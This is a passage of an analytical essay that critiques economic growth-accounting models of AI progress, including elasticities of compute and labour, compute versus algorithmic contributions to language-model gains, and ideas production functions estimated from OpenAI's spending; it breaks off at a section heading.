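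AI companies' own budgets suggest a much higher elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models these companies directly and lets the elasticity change with the mix of inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk instead apply the 2017 figure, 0.2, to all five decades. They warn that capital's share of income in the wider economy used to be lower. If the same was true in research, 0.2 is too high for the early years.

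### The 5:1 result

AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this 5:1 ratio with the elasticity. Compute that doubles every two years contributes

0.2 × (ln 2)/2 = (ln 2)/10

to output growth, which is exactly the growth rate of a quantity that doubles every ten years.

The calculation leaves out the labour and productivity terms of the growth-accounting equation. If compute alone accounts for all output growth, those two terms must cancel, so g_A = −0.8 g_L. That would mean either that labour did not grow or that productivity fell fast enough to offset its growth.

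Labour grew quickly for much of the period. Bureau of Labor Statistics data in *Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation*, which cover the same occupation that Douglas and Verstyuk use, show 276,000 computer systems analysts and scientists in 1983 and 1,810,000 in 2001, an increase of 11 per cent a year. At an elasticity of 0.8, labour contributed 0.084 a year to output growth, more than the 0.069 from compute. Together the two inputs should have doubled output every 4.5 years. For output to double only every ten years, productivity would have had to fall by 8 per cent a year and lose 78 per cent of its initial level by 2001.

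Broader counts give a similar picture before 2000. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) counts 157,000 mathematicians and information technologists in 1970 and 1,881,000 in 2000, and it lists programmers separately. Beckhusen's figures for all computer occupations rise from 450,000 in 1970 to 3.4 million in 2000 and 4.6 million in 2014. The table shows what each series implies if compute doubles every two years and productivity stays constant.

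| Labour series | Log growth rate of labour | Labour's contribution | Compute's share of input-driven growth | Predicted doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems analysts and scientists, 1983–2001 | 0.104 | 0.084 | 45% | 4.5 years |
| Mathematicians and information technologists, 1970–2000 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 51% | 5.1 years |
| All computer occupations, 1970–2000 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 56% | 5.6 years |
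| All computer occupations, 2000–2014 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 80% | 8.0 years |

The 5:1 result is therefore roughly right for the years after 2000, when hiring slowed. Douglas and Verstyuk find the same slowdown in their labour series, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* shows that full-time employment in computer and mathematical jobs fell from 3.05 million in 2000 to 2.94 million in 2006. For the three decades before 2000, the result holds only if productivity fell a lot.

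Research productivity may have fallen because good ideas became harder to find. Or the number of AI researchers may have grown more slowly than the number of systems analysts, in which case some of the apparent fall is an error in the labour data. Douglas and Verstyuk raise the opposite possibility in their conclusion, that research productivity is growing exponentially. Papers and patents don't show this growth. Both were mostly above the model's predictions in the early years and below them in the last decade, so they grew more slowly than the model predicted from the inputs.

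### How much the fit can prove

An R² of 0.88 or 0.93 can still leave room for errors of this size, because a model can score well on data that follow a smooth trend even when it gets the growth rate wrong. Suppose a model predicts only half of the true log growth rate. After the best vertical adjustment, its errors are half as large as the data's deviations from their average, so its R² is 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75.

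The same calculation shows that the data constrain α only loosely. If output doubles every ten years, compute doubles every two and labour is flat, any α between 0.1 and 0.3 gives an R² of at least 0.75. The test does rule out an elasticity of one, under which output would double as fast as compute. Douglas and Verstyuk make this comparison and rightly conclude that their model fits the data far better.

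The dataset is also small and mostly recent, with one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. Only about three of the 26 observations for papers come from before 2000, so the fit mainly tests the period in which labour grew slowly and the 5:1 result works best. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding between 1974 and 2000, do not stand out in their results, but these periods would be hard to see with one observation per decade.

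Even the yearly observations are far from independent, because the number of papers in one year is usually close to the number in the year before. Douglas and Verstyuk give this as a reason for keeping their model simple. Comparing changes rather than levels would be a stricter test, and doing so removed most of the apparent relationship in Thompson and colleagues' chess data.

### Why benchmarks improved faster

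The aggregate index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, three to four times as fast as the number of papers and patents over the whole period. Chess programs improved about as fast as the index, and the number of patents grew at a similar rate after 2012. If compute has an elasticity of 0.2, doubling it every two years cannot produce such fast growth.

Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the compute used for AI grew much faster than computing as a whole, because the training compute of milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If AI's total compute grew at that rate, it would have contributed 0.277 a year to output growth, as in the earlier worked example, and output would have doubled every 0.693/0.277 = 2.5 years. This matches the faster benchmarks, but it again attributes all the growth to compute and none to labour. If the number of researchers also grew by 10 per cent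 a year, the predicted doubling time would fall to two years.

The larger problem is that AI's share of all computing would have had to grow by an impossible amount. If the computing used for AI doubled every six months while all computing doubled every two years, then over 12 years the first would have doubled 24 times and the second six times. AI's share would therefore have doubled 18 times, growing about 262,000-fold. Even if AI research had used every computer in the United States in 2022, its share in 2010 would have been less than 0.0004 per cent.

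Training compute could grow this fast because the largest training runs used a growing share of AI researchers' compute. A record-setting model might once have needed only a few processors for a few days, while later ones occupied whole data centres for months. Douglas and Verstyuk recognise that training compute and the total stock of compute are different quantities and call them "plausibly related", but the estimate for one is a poor substitute for an estimate of the other.

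The indicator based on Nvidia's revenue implies a smaller correction. It rose sixfold between 2010 and 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, AI's compute doubled every 1.4 years and contributed 0.099 a year, enough to double output every seven years. This estimate may be too low, because graphics processors provide more operations per dollar than ordinary computers, so AI's share of computation probably rose faster than its share of spending.

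Growth in the number of researchers could account for the rest. If their number grew by 20 per cent a year, which is modest compared with recent hiring at leading AI companies, the two inputs together would double output every 2.8 years, and compute would supply only 40 per cent of the growth from these inputs. Better software is another possible explanation. Douglas and Verstyuk treat an algorithm that needs fewer operations as equivalent to extra computing power, but their compute series measures only hardware, so these savings count as productivity. The benchmark data are compatible with all of these explanations, and in some of them compute is not the largest contributor.

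### One elasticity for six scales

Rescaling output, for example from Y to Y², changes the sum of the two elasticities but not their ratio. Constant returns to scale require the elasticities to add up to one, so Y or Y² can have constant returns, but not both. At best, the income shares show that labour's elasticity is four times that of compute, and getting a value of 0.2 for compute also requires assuming constant returns.

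Constant returns make sense for papers, since two identical laboratories should publish about twice as many as one. There is no similar reason to expect two laboratories to double a chess program's strength, and what doubling means depends on how strength is measured. Douglas and Verstyuk divide the Elo rating by 400 and treat the result as the logarithm of output, so output is the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Those odds double with every 120 Elo points, which takes 3.2 years at the 37.6 points a year in Thompson and colleagues' data. If output were the rating itself, a program rated 2,000 would need another 53 years to double it at the same pace, so an elasticity of 0.2 cannot be correct on both scales.

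The outputs also differ in that the number of papers is a yearly flow, whereas a benchmark record reflects everything the field has learned so far. If compute, labour and productivity all stayed constant for a decade, the model would reasonably predict the same number of papers every year. But it would also predict no improvement on any benchmark, even with thousands of researchers still at work. Douglas and Verstyuk mention the related problem that records do not fall, so if compute and labour both shrank, an unchanged record would imply in the model that productivity had risen.

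### The comparison with scaling laws

A *scaling law* describes how the performance of a type of AI model improves as developers train it with more resources. Douglas and Verstyuk write it as Y = C^α′, where Y is performance and C is training compute. In most of the studies they cite, α′ is between 0.05 and 0.15, although one study of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, found values as high as 0.6.

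The exponent comes from experiments on the size of a model, P, and the amount of training data, D. A typical law for the error rate is

error = minimum + B/D^β + G/P^γ

where B and G are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D. If β and γ are equal, the best use of extra compute is to increase both factors in the same proportion, so each grows with the square root of C. The part of the error that training can remove then falls in proportion to C^(−β/2), which means that α′ is β/2. With α′ at 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of that error.

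Douglas and Verstyuk regard the similarity between α′ (about 0.1) and α (0.2) as further evidence for their model. This evidence is weak because the two exponents measure different things. In a scaling-law experiment, researchers keep the method fixed and vary the compute for a single training run. In the economic model, compute means the whole stock of hardware, and the output includes new methods as well as better models. Douglas and Verstyuk describe this difference and say it is unclear whether the two values should agree.

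Like the elasticities, α′ depends on the scale used to measure performance. Scaling laws also have no term for labour, so they can't test that half of the economic model.

### Moore's law and the underrated input

Douglas and Verstyuk credit Moore's law as the main driver of past progress, but they call labour the most underappreciated input because, with an elasticity of 0.8, adding researchers raises output almost in proportion. They infer that AI will need more highly skilled researchers, especially as Moore's law slows.

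By the break-even rule, compute that doubles every two years contributes more than labour if the number of researchers grows by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 1983 and 2001, the occupation that Douglas and Verstyuk use to count researchers grew by 11 per cent a year, so by their elasticities labour contributed slightly more than compute. The case that Moore's law contributed more than labour is much stronger after 2000.

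The evidence for a high labour elasticity comes almost entirely from the wage data. After 2000 the workforce grew so slowly that cutting the elasticity from 0.8 to 0.4 would have lowered predicted output growth by less than one percentage point a year. The AI data from those years therefore provide little evidence for one value over the other.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents expected the greatest loss from halving the fall in computing costs, and the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms. But the estimates were fairly even across the inputs, which the paper presents as evidence against the view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. The paper also cautions that some respondents may have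 misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0 or 100 per cent.

Douglas and Verstyuk's function gives a different ranking from the survey. Halving the number of researchers would lower yearly output by 43 per cent. If computing costs had halved every four years instead of every two, output at the end of the decade would be 29 per cent lower. But the survey answers don't directly test the elasticities, because halving researcher effort reduces the amount of an input, while halving the rate at which computing costs fall reduces how fast an input grows.

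## How much of recent language-model progress came from training compute?

Douglas and Verstyuk had to use the whole American stock of computers as a stand-in for the compute that AI used. Analysts can test compute's contribution more directly with language models, because they can estimate each model's training compute and compare it with the model's performance. But the studies that do this have no term for labour. They divide progress between training compute and everything else, which they usually call "algorithms".

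### How fast compute has grown

Training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Fivefold growth is a log growth rate of 1.61 a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown more slowly. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 2.6-fold over a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

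Training compute could grow faster than the world's computing capacity partly because runs became longer, and a longer run gets more computation out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. After accounting for this, the computing power each run uses at any moment has still grown about 3.6-fold a year, so the largest runs have probably taken a rising share of world capacity.

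Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts, with shares based on log growth rates.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Log growth rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.52 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.43 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.34 | 27% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat below the direct estimate of 4.2-fold, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models.

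Faster chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The cost figures in *Trends in AI* imply a similar split. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year. Together these would raise training compute 5.2-fold a year, and higher spending would account for about three-quarters of that growth in log terms. Douglas and Verstyuk's main driver, the falling price of computing, therefore accounts for only a minority of the recent growth.

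### Separating compute from algorithms

Most studies fit an equation of roughly this form to data on many models:

S = k ln C + m t + constant

S is performance, C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient k is the gain in S from raising ln C by one, and m is the yearly gain in S among models with the same compute. If ln C grows by g_C a year, S rises by k g_C + m a year, and compute's share of that improvement is k g_C / (k g_C + m). A year of better methods raises S as much as increasing ln C by m/k does, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(m/k) a year.

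Like productivity in growth accounting, m is a residual, so it also includes improvements in the quality of the training data.

Some studies use equations in which the value of one input depends on the amount of the other. The credit each input gets then depends on the order in which an analyst adds them. The Shapley method, from cooperative game theory, averages over every possible order. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors on a test. It would make 10 with much more compute, 50 with better algorithms alone, and 5 with both.

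| Order | Errors removed by compute | Errors removed by algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 90 | 5 |
| Algorithms first | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 67.5 | 27.5 |

If compute cuts errors tenfold and algorithms halve them, 100 errors fall to 5. Compute removes 90 of those 95 errors if it is applied first and 45 if it is applied second. Averaging the two orders credits compute with 67.5 errors, or 71 per cent of the reduction. Weighting the orders equally is a convention, and the result also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is 77 per cent in either order.

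The method also needs results for combinations of software and compute from different years, which people may not have tried. Researchers have tried such combinations for programs that solve logic problems. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, 2019 software running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as software from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. Nobody has trained a 2012 language model with 2023 compute, so analysts use their fitted equations to predict the results.

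### Images and early language models

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI applied the Shapley method to about a hundred models that classify ImageNet images. They attributed roughly 45 per cent of progress to compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to larger datasets. They estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

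An earlier study measured how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found a 44-fold reduction. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result depends on the performance target. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem unimportant, but they may be unable to reach a hard one with any realistic amount, which makes algorithms seem to explain everything. The choice of target can change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

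In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law for model size, P, and training data, D, and let the efficiency with which models use each grow at a constant rate:

error = B/(D e^(dt))^β + G/(P e^(pt))^γ

Here d and p are the yearly efficiency gains. The preferred version of the equation leaves out the minimum error. The fitted equation implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The Epoch AI team later widened this to a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months.

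Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that trend is equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold, which is 58 per cent of the combined growth on a log scale. Ho and colleagues advise caution about the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data shows a compute saving as large as 10,000-fold.

In their Shapley analysis, compute accounts for a larger share of progress. The table combines model size with data, and parameter efficiency with data efficiency. It includes LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and transformers, a 2017 design that processes the words of a passage together and underlies today's language models.

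| Models compared | Larger models and datasets | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

These shares depend heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve at a constant rate. The equation includes each model's date but not its methods. GPT-2 came out a year after the transformer in the last row, so the equation attributes one year of average progress to algorithms, whatever the designers changed. Likewise, the step from LSTMs to transformers counts as two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for transformers, they found that the design improved performance as much as using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

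The problem with the chess data also applies here, because developers introduced better algorithms while they were scaling up compute. The equation overstates compute's contribution if the laboratories with the most compute in a given year also have the best algorithms, and understates it if laboratories with less compute have the better algorithms. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that this bias, which the economist Parker Whitfill pointed out, could mean that algorithms improved as much as nine times more slowly than the 2024 study estimated.

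### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces this bias by estimating the effect of compute only within families of models that share the same methods and data. This is similar to the weather agency giving an unchanged program more computing time. The families are Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The paper measures performance with a single capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks.

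The average slope, k, of capability against the natural log of training compute is 0.168. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which about 0.30 would have come without any growth in training compute. Compute growth therefore accounted for about 46 per cent of the gain. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). But the slope varies from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, and the plausible contribution of algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute's share could be from about 10 to 80 per cent.

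The share may also have fallen recently. Ho and colleagues found a break in the capability trend in April 2024, when yearly gains rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute contributed 0.27 units a year in both periods, so its share dropped from 77 to 39 per cent. The evidence for a sudden break is weak, since the same test detected an acceleration that wasn't there in 38 per cent of trials on artificial data. But there is other evidence that progress has sped up. Globaia reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

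Part of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They use much more inference compute, which these equations omit. A study that includes only training compute will therefore count the benefit of longer reasoning as algorithmic progress.

Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* replaces benchmarks with the time people need for professional tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked either without AI or with one of 13 models. Time per task fell by 0.083 log units for each year of model progress. Ten times as much training compute went with a fall of 0.061, and compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, so its contribution was

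0.061 × log₁₀ 6.1 ≈ 0.048

Merali attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithms and reports a split of 56 per cent for compute and 44 per cent for algorithms, although these figures give 58 and 42. This discrepancy matters far less than the uncertainty in the compute coefficient, whose p-value of about 0.31 implies a standard error about as large as the estimate. Within one standard error of the estimate, compute's share ranges from about zero to more than 100 per cent.

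The experiment also shows that the measured effect of training compute depends on which output is graded. When the models worked alone, ten times as much training compute raised their grades by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The grades of people who worked with the models did not rise with compute. People improved the output of weaker models but made the output of the best ones worse.

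### Catching up is faster than advancing

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much higher rates of algorithmic progress. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines are fitted to only two models. Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

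These rates describe how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing result. Matching a result is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because the later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. A critic commenting on Scher's post adds that newer models may score higher partly because developers tuned them for the benchmarks. The catch-up rates help predict how quickly a capability will spread, but they are a poor guide to what advanced the frontier.

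The next table shows compute's share of growth in effective compute under each of the main frontier estimates, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year. The two threefold estimates and their ranges come from Ho's review, which also gives his best guess of tenfold.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3× (1.5–64×) | 59% (28–80%) |
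| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× (2–40×) | 59% (30–70%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1–50×) | 47% (29–100%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 10× (2–50×) | 41% (29–70%) |

The central estimates make compute roughly half of the story, and the ranges allow either input to dominate.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The table assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, after failing to find anything like a 22,000-fold saving in small experiments.

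They began by removing modern components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, raised the total to about 76.

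Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Such a gap grows when error falls faster with compute in one design than in the other. Suppose an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and a transformer's in proportion to C^(−b). To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the transformer's saving grows in proportion to

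C^(b/a − 1)

If b were 25 per cent larger than a, 10,000 times as much compute would make the saving ten times as large. But modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate as versions without the newer components, so the gains from those components stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

Another gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to use compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The correction made little difference to small training runs, but its benefit increased with the size of the run.

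When the savings are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla rebalancing by 3.7, and all the other innovations together by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and the rebalancing for 16 per cent. At 10^16 operations, a tiny training run by current standards, the total saving may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

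The large estimates are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. Better tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The conclusion about shares is more robust than the total, because the two innovations still accounted for most of the log gains when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent.

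### The choice of reference model

If compute savings from better algorithms depend on scale, the split between compute and algorithms depends on which older model the analyst uses for comparison. Steven Byrnes gives a simple example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only scale until 2025. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold over those years, so an analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms have not changed since 2018.

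Suppose training compute grew 10,000-fold over the same years. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute grew 100,000-fold, and algorithms supplied a fifth of that growth on a log scale. Measured against the 2018 transformer, effective compute grew 10,000-fold, all of it from training compute. Both calculations are correct. The LSTM is the right reference for measuring how much the switch to transformers helps today, and the 2018 transformer is the right one for measuring what research added after 2018.

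Gundlach and colleagues obtain the same contrast for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. In practice, though, the advantage of mixture of experts may not be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it increases with compute, with savings of 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

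Another option is to hold compute fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

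### Would researchers have found other methods?

The 155-fold figure measures how much the methods that researchers actually developed help at a small scale. Those researchers worked while training runs were growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large runs. If compute had not grown, they might have put the same effort into methods that help small runs. The figure therefore does not show how far algorithms would have improved without compute growth.

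The Chinchilla correction supports this reply. Byrnes points out that the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and that researchers discovered it fairly soon after that. A field that never scaled up would therefore have lost little by not having the correction.

Compute also helped researchers find the method, since exposing the mistake took a series of expensive training runs. Forethought argues more generally that larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers could hardly miss its advantage.

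It is less clear whether major discoveries need large training runs. Henry Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. He draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which his team reviewed the literature and ran experiments on a small version of GPT-2. A commenter replied that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a memory-saving technique) in runs of about 10^19 operations, roughly an hour's work for one modern AI chip. The commenter also noted that multi-query attention was the only supposedly scale-dependent method the team had tested, and that it is meant to make inference, not training, more efficient.

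The reply is convincing about where researchers first tried these ideas, but less so about how they knew which ones to keep. Ho's review cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small trials but fail in large ones.

### Why "algorithms" does not mean "researchers"

Even if we knew exactly how much progress came from training compute and how much from algorithms, we would not know how much came from research labour. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms comes from better data, on which companies spend billions of dollars, including payments to outside experts who write training examples. Seven years after GPT-2, a small model called nanochat matched it at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes roughly guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 to this saving, cheaper hardware 6, better learning algorithms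 5 and more efficient use of the hardware 2.5.

Besides experiment compute, the residual includes the compute that companies use to generate synthetic training data and to train large models that they distil into smaller ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes about 46 per cent of progress to growth in training compute and 54 per cent to the residual. If these uses of compute accounted for a third of the residual, compute of all kinds would account for 64 per cent of progress, and if they accounted for two-thirds, 82 per cent. None of these studies measured compute's share of the residual.

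## How do researchers and compute combine to improve algorithms?

The residual that studies of language models call "algorithms" contains the work of researchers and the experiment compute they used. To divide it, economists use an *ideas production function*, an equation for how fast a stock of knowledge grows. Most work on AI adapts the version that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

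dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) F^λ

A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, not productivity as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas function. The left-hand side is the improvement per year. F is research effort, which combines experiment compute, K, with research labour, L. In the simplest version, F is a Cobb-Douglas function, K^α L^(1−α).

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much more a field discovers per year when it does more research in parallel. It is usually at most one, because research teams duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the yearly improvement by 41 per cent.

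The exponent β measures how much harder further ideas are to find. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the log growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ F^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a given research effort brings the same percentage gain in efficiency every year. If β is one, that gain halves each time efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate, which means that β is above zero. They report similar evidence from studies of software and AI.

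Assuming constant returns to scale is harmless in this model, although it was doubtful for the six outputs in Douglas and Verstyuk's study. Nobody observes research effort directly, so its units are arbitrary, and λ captures any increasing or diminishing returns.

The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With enough researchers, it would predict unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. This weakness matters less at the growth rates of the past decade.

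### Progress with a fixed staff

Suppose that the number of researchers and their experiment compute both stay constant. The equation then has a simple solution:

A^β = A₀^β + βθF^λ t

The right-hand side grows by the same amount every year, so efficiency keeps improving. With β = 1, a starting efficiency of 1 and a starting log growth rate of 1.1, which would triple efficiency in a year if it lasted, efficiency rises by 1.1 units a year and reaches 12 after ten years. But the growth rate falls to 0.52 after one year and to 0.09 after ten. If ideas had not become harder to find, the same researchers and compute would have raised efficiency about 60,000-fold over those ten years.

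A field with a flat headcount still adds researcher-years, and its knowledge depends on that running total, which Douglas and Verstyuk's function leaves out.

When effort grows, progress can hold a steady pace. Taking logarithms of the equation for g_A and differentiating gives

yearly change in ln g_A = λ g_F − β g_A

The first term is the boost from growing effort and the second is the drag from harder ideas. If efficiency grows too fast, the drag outweighs the boost and growth slows. If it grows too slowly, the reverse happens. Growth settles where the two cancel:

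g_A = (λ/β) g_F = (λ/β) [α g_K + (1−α) g_L]

This is the growth-accounting equation with a multiplier λ/β, the *return to research*, in front. If this return equals one, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes only months while the inputs grow as fast as they have. The formula gives a similar result unless λ is small. Near the steady state, half of any gap closes in (ln 2)/(λ g_F) years. This is about seven months when λ is one and effort grows at a log rate of 1.15 per year.

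If the number of researchers and experiment compute both stay flat, growth in algorithmic efficiency drifts towards zero. But if compute keeps growing at rate g_K, efficiency growth settles at a constant rate of (λ/β) α g_K even with a flat headcount, however hard ideas have become to find, because the growing compute makes up for the difficulty.

### What OpenAI's spending implies

The steady-state equation needs a value for α. Ho and Whitfill take theirs from OpenAI's budget, using the principle that a cost-minimising company's spending shares equal its elasticities. The principle holds because such a company has found its cheapest mix only when the last dollar brings the same gain on either input:

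(gain from one more unit of K) / p_K = (gain from one more unit of L) / p_L

Here p_K and p_L are the prices of compute and labour. An input's elasticity is the gain from one more unit, multiplied by the number of units and divided by total effort. The condition therefore implies that the ratio of the two elasticities equals the ratio of spending on the two inputs. Since the elasticities sum to one, each equals its input's share of the budget.

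In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59 per cent of the total. Ho and Whitfill also calculated compute's share using only research staff, with their stock counted as pay, and a broader set of research costs, which gave about 75 per cent. They used the midpoint, 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, although that total includes the final training runs.

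For the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's log growth rates at 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, or 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Research effort then grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

On these figures, compute supplied 76 per cent of the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, a log growth rate of about 1.1. Dividing this by the 1.15 growth rate of research effort gives a return to research of about 0.95. If OpenAI had kept its headcount flat while its compute grew at the same pace, efficiency growth would have settled at about 2.3-fold a year.

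The inputs to this calculation are rough, and it leaves out the outside research that OpenAI learns from. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic staff and compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimated return to research. They also assume a constant pace of algorithmic progress, though they call the evidence for it weak. When they measured effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimate of the return for language models was above one. Separate estimates of λ and β are even rougher, and only their ratio has much empirical support. Some earlier values of λ exceed one, which would mean that researchers get in each other's way less as their numbers grow.

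Whitfill and colleagues later quote the 0.67 in an appendix as the elasticity of labour. That must be a slip, because the return of 0.95 that they quote beside it follows only if 0.67 is the elasticity of compute. If 0.67 were the elasticity of labour, the return would be 1.10.

The swap makes a large difference to the break-even rule. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, a log growth rate of 0.47. With compute's elasticity at 0.67, compute contributes more than labour once its log growth rate passes

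0.47 × 0.33/0.67 ≈ 0.23

which is growth of only 1.26-fold a year. If labour had the 0.67, the threshold would be 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew fast enough to pass either.

### Counting the staff

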